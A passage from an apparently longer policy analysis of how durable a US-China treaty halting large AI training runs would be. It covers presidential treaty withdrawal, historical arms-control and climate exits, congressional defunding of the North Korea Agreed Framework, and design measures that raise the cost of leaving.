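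Small omissions would matter more in a halt. Suppose negotiators working through a weekend copied the draft's ban on training new models above 10^24 FLOP but left out its separate cap on further training of existing models. A company could then train an existing model in a hundred runs of just under 10^24 FLOP each, adding nearly 10^26 FLOP without breaking the treaty.

Announcing talks could lead AI developers to rush to start training runs. Governments carried out 178 nuclear tests in 1962, more than in any other year, while diplomats in Geneva were discussing a ban. Developers who expected a limit within months would have a strong reason to start their largest runs immediately, and a training run is easier to bring forward than a bomb test.

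A temporary freeze on new large runs, modeled on SALT I, would reduce both dangers. It could last a year while the Senate held hearings on a full treaty. The freeze would still need a way to check compliance from its first day, and that is the hardest part to improvise. Scientists had worked on detecting nuclear tests for five years by the time Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on a ban. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in May 2024, in Geneva. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told Axios that Beijing often sent diplomats without technical expertise to talks in that period and used them mainly to gather information about the United States.

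## Would a halt survive the next election?

Even a carefully drafted halt treaty that 67 senators approved could be short-lived, because presidents have long ended treaties on their own. Congress has only recently begun trying to limit that power, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

### Who can end a treaty

The Constitution describes how the president and the Senate make a treaty, but not how the country leaves one. In the nineteenth century presidents usually ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate. In 1899 William McKinley acted alone to end parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland, and over the next century this became normal practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

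The leading case on whether a president can end a treaty alone arose from an earlier agreement with Beijing. When Jimmy Carter recognised the People's Republic of China, he announced that the United States would end its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator from Arizona, and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that Carter needed Congress's approval, but an appeals court ruled that he did not. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding the question. Four justices called it a political question. Lewis Powell voted for dismissal only because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter. He wrote that if it had, the Court would have had a duty to settle the dispute.

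According to the website Just Security, the mainstream legal view is that a president may unilaterally withdraw from a treaty if its terms allow withdrawal and neither a statute nor the Senate's resolution of consent forbids it. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, argued in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018) that presidents have no such general power. In 2020, defending Trump's exit from the Open Skies Treaty, the Justice Department claimed that the power belongs to the president alone and that Congress cannot restrict it. The treaty let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Congress had required 120 days' warning before Trump gave notice of withdrawal, but he ignored the requirement. Two House Democrats said he had broken the law (Reif and Bugos, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, 2020), but Congress took no formal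 action.

Congress answered the Justice Department's claim with a December 2023 law that bars the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also bars the president from spending federal money on leaving. According to Lawfare, the drafters wanted to give Congress the strongest possible position in court. The Congressional Research Service thinks judges would now be less likely to call the matter a political question, but it is unclear who could sue. Individual members of Congress usually cannot, and negotiators dropped a clause that would have authorised a lawsuit on behalf of either house.

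Nobody has tested the law restricting withdrawal from NATO. In April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026, *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?*). In September a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed a stricter version that would end any step towards withdrawal after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*).

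### Six agreements that ended

Trump left at least 12 major agreements in his first term, five of them Article II treaties, according to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023). In January 2026 he announced withdrawal from more than 60 agreements and organisations at once (Nevitt and Patel, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, 2026). The table covers the six endings most relevant to a halt. Dates for the nuclear treaties come from the Arms Control Association, and those for the Paris climate agreement from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

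| Agreement | Legal form | How long it bound or guided the United States | Stated reason for ending it | Political price at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty | 1972–2002, almost 30 years | It prevented defences against "rogue-state" missiles | A lawsuit by 32 House members, which a judge dismissed |
| INF Treaty | Article II treaty | 1988–2019, 31 years | Russia had built a forbidden missile, and China was not bound | Criticism, mainly from Democrats |
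| Open Skies | Article II treaty | 2002–2020, almost 19 years | Russia restricted flights over some areas | Complaints that Trump had broken the notice law |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | 2016–2018, just over two years | Trump called it one-sided and too narrow | 63 per cent opposed leaving in a CNN poll |
| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | 2016–2020 and 2021–2026, four years and almost five | It cost the American economy too much | 59 per cent opposed leaving in a 2017 poll |
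| New START | Article II treaty | 2011–2026, 15 years | Trump called it "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated" | Resolutions from Democrats asking for new talks |

All four treaties outlasted the first change of party in the White House, but the two agreements that Obama made without a Senate vote did not. That is only six cases, and a treaty that can win 67 votes probably had wide support to begin with, so legal form may matter less than the comparison suggests. A Republican president's signature did not protect a treaty in the long run either. Republican presidents signed the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, and later ones withdrew from all three.

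None of these decisions seems to have lost a president an election. The Senate approved George W. Bush's next arms treaty 95 to 0, nine months after he left the ABM Treaty. Trump left the Paris Agreement against the wishes of most Americans, and he won the 2024 election after promising to leave it again.

The consequences abroad were larger. START II, a treaty banning land-based missiles with several warheads, never took effect because Russia's parliament had made its approval conditional on changes to the ABM Treaty. Iran began to exceed the nuclear deal's limits on its uranium a year after Trump left the deal, and Biden could not restore it.

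New START ended through inaction. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Biden and Vladimir Putin had used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep its limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). He wanted a better treaty instead, but nearly eight months later the two governments had still not begun to negotiate one (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). A fixed-term halt could end the same way if a president put off deciding whether to renew it.

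### The deal Congress starved

A hostile Congress can also weaken an agreement that the president wants to keep. On 21 October 1994 the Clinton administration signed the Agreed Framework, a political commitment, with North Korea. North Korea would freeze the reactors that American officials suspected of serving a weapons programme. In return an international consortium would build it two reactors less useful for making bombs, and the United States would supply fuel oil until they were running, according to the Arms Control Association.

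Less than three weeks later Republicans won both houses of Congress. They could obstruct the deal without voting it down, because the oil required new money every year. Clinton had promised North Korea's leader in a letter to use all the powers of his office to find the funds, "subject to the approval of Congress", as the Heritage Foundation's *The Second Anniversary of the U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Accord* reported. The yearly cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million (Congressional Research Service, 2002). In October 1998 Congress balked at providing $35 million, even though General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told senators that the deal served American security (Carnegie Endowment, 1998). Oil often arrived late, and the reactors fell years behind schedule.

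By mid-2001 North Korea was demanding compensation for the delays, while Republican leaders in Congress were urging George W. Bush to reconsider the terms (Nuclear Threat Initiative). In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The consortium stopped shipping oil, and North Korea restarted its reactor.

Congress was only partly to blame. North Korea was secretly enriching uranium and might have broken the deal even if the oil had arrived on time. The freeze on its plutonium program also held for eight years. But American delays gave North Korea a grievance and made the agreement hard to defend. During an AI halt, Congress could cut the inspectors' budget by half without voting on the treaty, and Chinese officials would notice the missed inspections.

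### Why a halt would be harder to keep

Most arms treaties require little from a president after the weapons are gone, because the government only has to not build more. Under a halt, officials would have to keep inspecting private companies and be ready to prosecute them, so a president could end it by telling the Justice Department not to enforce it.

Trump has already declined to enforce the TikTok law, which gave the app's Chinese owner until 19 January 2025 to sell. On his first day back in office he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he renewed the order several times. Apple and Google, which faced enormous fines for distributing the app, put it back in their stores after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be held liable. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, so an AI executive who trained a forbidden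 model under a friendly president could still face trial under the next one. The TikTok case suggests that a similar letter might be enough to reassure that executive.

The reward for leaving would also grow with time. Suppose that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, and that chips give 40 per cent more computation per dollar each year. The same budget would then buy 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times as much effective training each year, and about 310 times as much after four years. A president inaugurated four years into the halt would therefore give up far more by staying in than the president who signed it. If the treaty's ban on efficiency research slowed both gains to 20 per cent a year, the budget would buy only about four times as much after four years. The research ban may be the draft's most vulnerable provision in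 court, but it would do much to help the treaty last.

Other changes would have the opposite effect. Restarting would take longer because engineers would have moved to other work and companies would have built fewer data centres. China would also gain more by leaving, and an American president would have to weigh that.

A lapse would also be harder to repair, because any model trained during it would still exist after a later president rejoined the treaty. The United States was out of the Paris Agreement for only 107 days before Biden brought it back in, and little changed. In 107 days, 100,000 H100 chips running at full rated speed could perform about 9 × 10^26 operations, some 900 times the draft's limit for a training run.

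### Raising the price of leaving

A long notice period can keep a country in an agreement until after an election. Members of the Paris Agreement could not give notice of withdrawal for its first three years, and then had to wait another year to leave. Trump announced in June 2017 that the US would withdraw, but the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. When he withdrew the US again in 2025, only the one-year wait applied. A notice period offers less protection when a president alleges cheating. In February 2019 the Trump administration gave six months' notice under the INF Treaty and suspended US obligations at the same time, because Russia was in breach.

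A halt agreement that barred withdrawal for several years would also worry the Pentagon, since the Joint Chiefs made the ability to withdraw quickly a condition of their support for the 1963 test ban. The agreement could make withdrawal slow for a president who had changed course and fast after a published finding that China had cheated. Much would then depend on which official made the finding.

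A law enforcing the halt would be harder for a new president to undo than the treaty itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that leaving NATO would not repeal the many laws that refer to it, because repeal takes a new act of Congress. The penalties for training a forbidden model would likewise stay in force after a president left the treaty, unless Congress had written them to lapse, and 41 senators could filibuster a repeal. The law would then restrict American companies but not Chinese ones, so senators would probably insist from the start that it apply only while China complied.

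A halt's funding needs separate protection. Congress set a floor of 76,000 American troops in Europe for 2026, but wrote it as a condition on that year's funds, which ended on 30 September, according to Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026). Congress could pay for the inspectors for five years at a time or give their agency a permanent source of income. That would protect the funding from a hostile Congress but not from a hostile president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress, yet in February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, declined the next payment.

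Staged restrictions have a mixed record. The Montreal Protocol's gradual cuts lasted because chemical companies that had switched to substitutes did not want to go back. START II and its planned successor failed because each step needed new consent and depended on the one before. Stages that take effect automatically seem more likely to last than those that legislators must approve one by one.

The protection with the best record of keeping an agreement in place is an industry that would lose money if it ended. American free trade agreements allow withdrawal on notice (Congressional Research Service, 2016), and in April 2017 Trump was close to giving notice under NAFTA. Farm and business groups objected, and his agriculture secretary showed him a map of the areas that would suffer, many of which had voted for him. He renegotiated instead. Few industries would have a similar stake in preserving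 a halt. Companies that monitor chips or sell inspection equipment would want it to last, but they would be far smaller than Nvidia, and AI developers that profited from existing models would still expect to earn more from new ones.

### A treaty signed before January 2029

If Trump signed a halt, the first worry would be his record, since he ended or let lapse five of the six agreements in the table. He has treated his own deals somewhat better. In March 2025 he put tariffs on Canadian and Mexican goods despite the trade agreement he had negotiated to replace NAFTA, but within days he exempted goods that met its rules.

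The Senate that sits from January 2027, with the Democratic majority elected in the midterms, could do the most to protect the treaty before voting on it. Its resolution of consent could forbid withdrawal without another Senate vote. Such a limit is valid under the mainstream legal view, though the Justice Department would presumably reject it. Congress could repeat the limit in the penalties law and also authorise each house to sue, a step it did not take for NATO. Trump objected in 2019 to a much weaker rule that required only notice before withdrawal from the Open Skies treaty. But these terms would mostly bind the next president, so one with months left in office would give up little by accepting them.

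Suppose the treaty took effect on 1 July 2028 with the Paris Agreement's withdrawal timetable. No president could lawfully leave before 1 July 2032, so Trump's successor would have to keep the treaty for most of a term or break it openly, which would release China at once. If Trump had made only a political commitment, his successor could drop it on the first day in office.

A Republican successor who had promised to beat China would probably enforce the treaty weakly rather than withdraw, because that would be quicker. The TikTok case shows how this could happen. A Democrat would have better reasons to keep a treaty that most Democratic senators had voted for, but might not. Biden criticised the exit from the Open Skies Treaty as a candidate, then declined to rejoin because Russia was still breaking the rules and returning might "send the wrong message" (Congressional Research Service's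 *The Open Skies Treaty*, 2021). Evidence of hidden Chinese chips could likewise lead a Democratic president to abandon the AI treaty.

Even a Democratic president committed to the halt would need Congress to keep funding it. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm election since the Second World War except those of 1998 and 2002. By January 2031, a Democrat elected in 2028 could face a Republican House, as Clinton did after the 1994 midterms, and would have to ask it to fund the inspectors' salaries.
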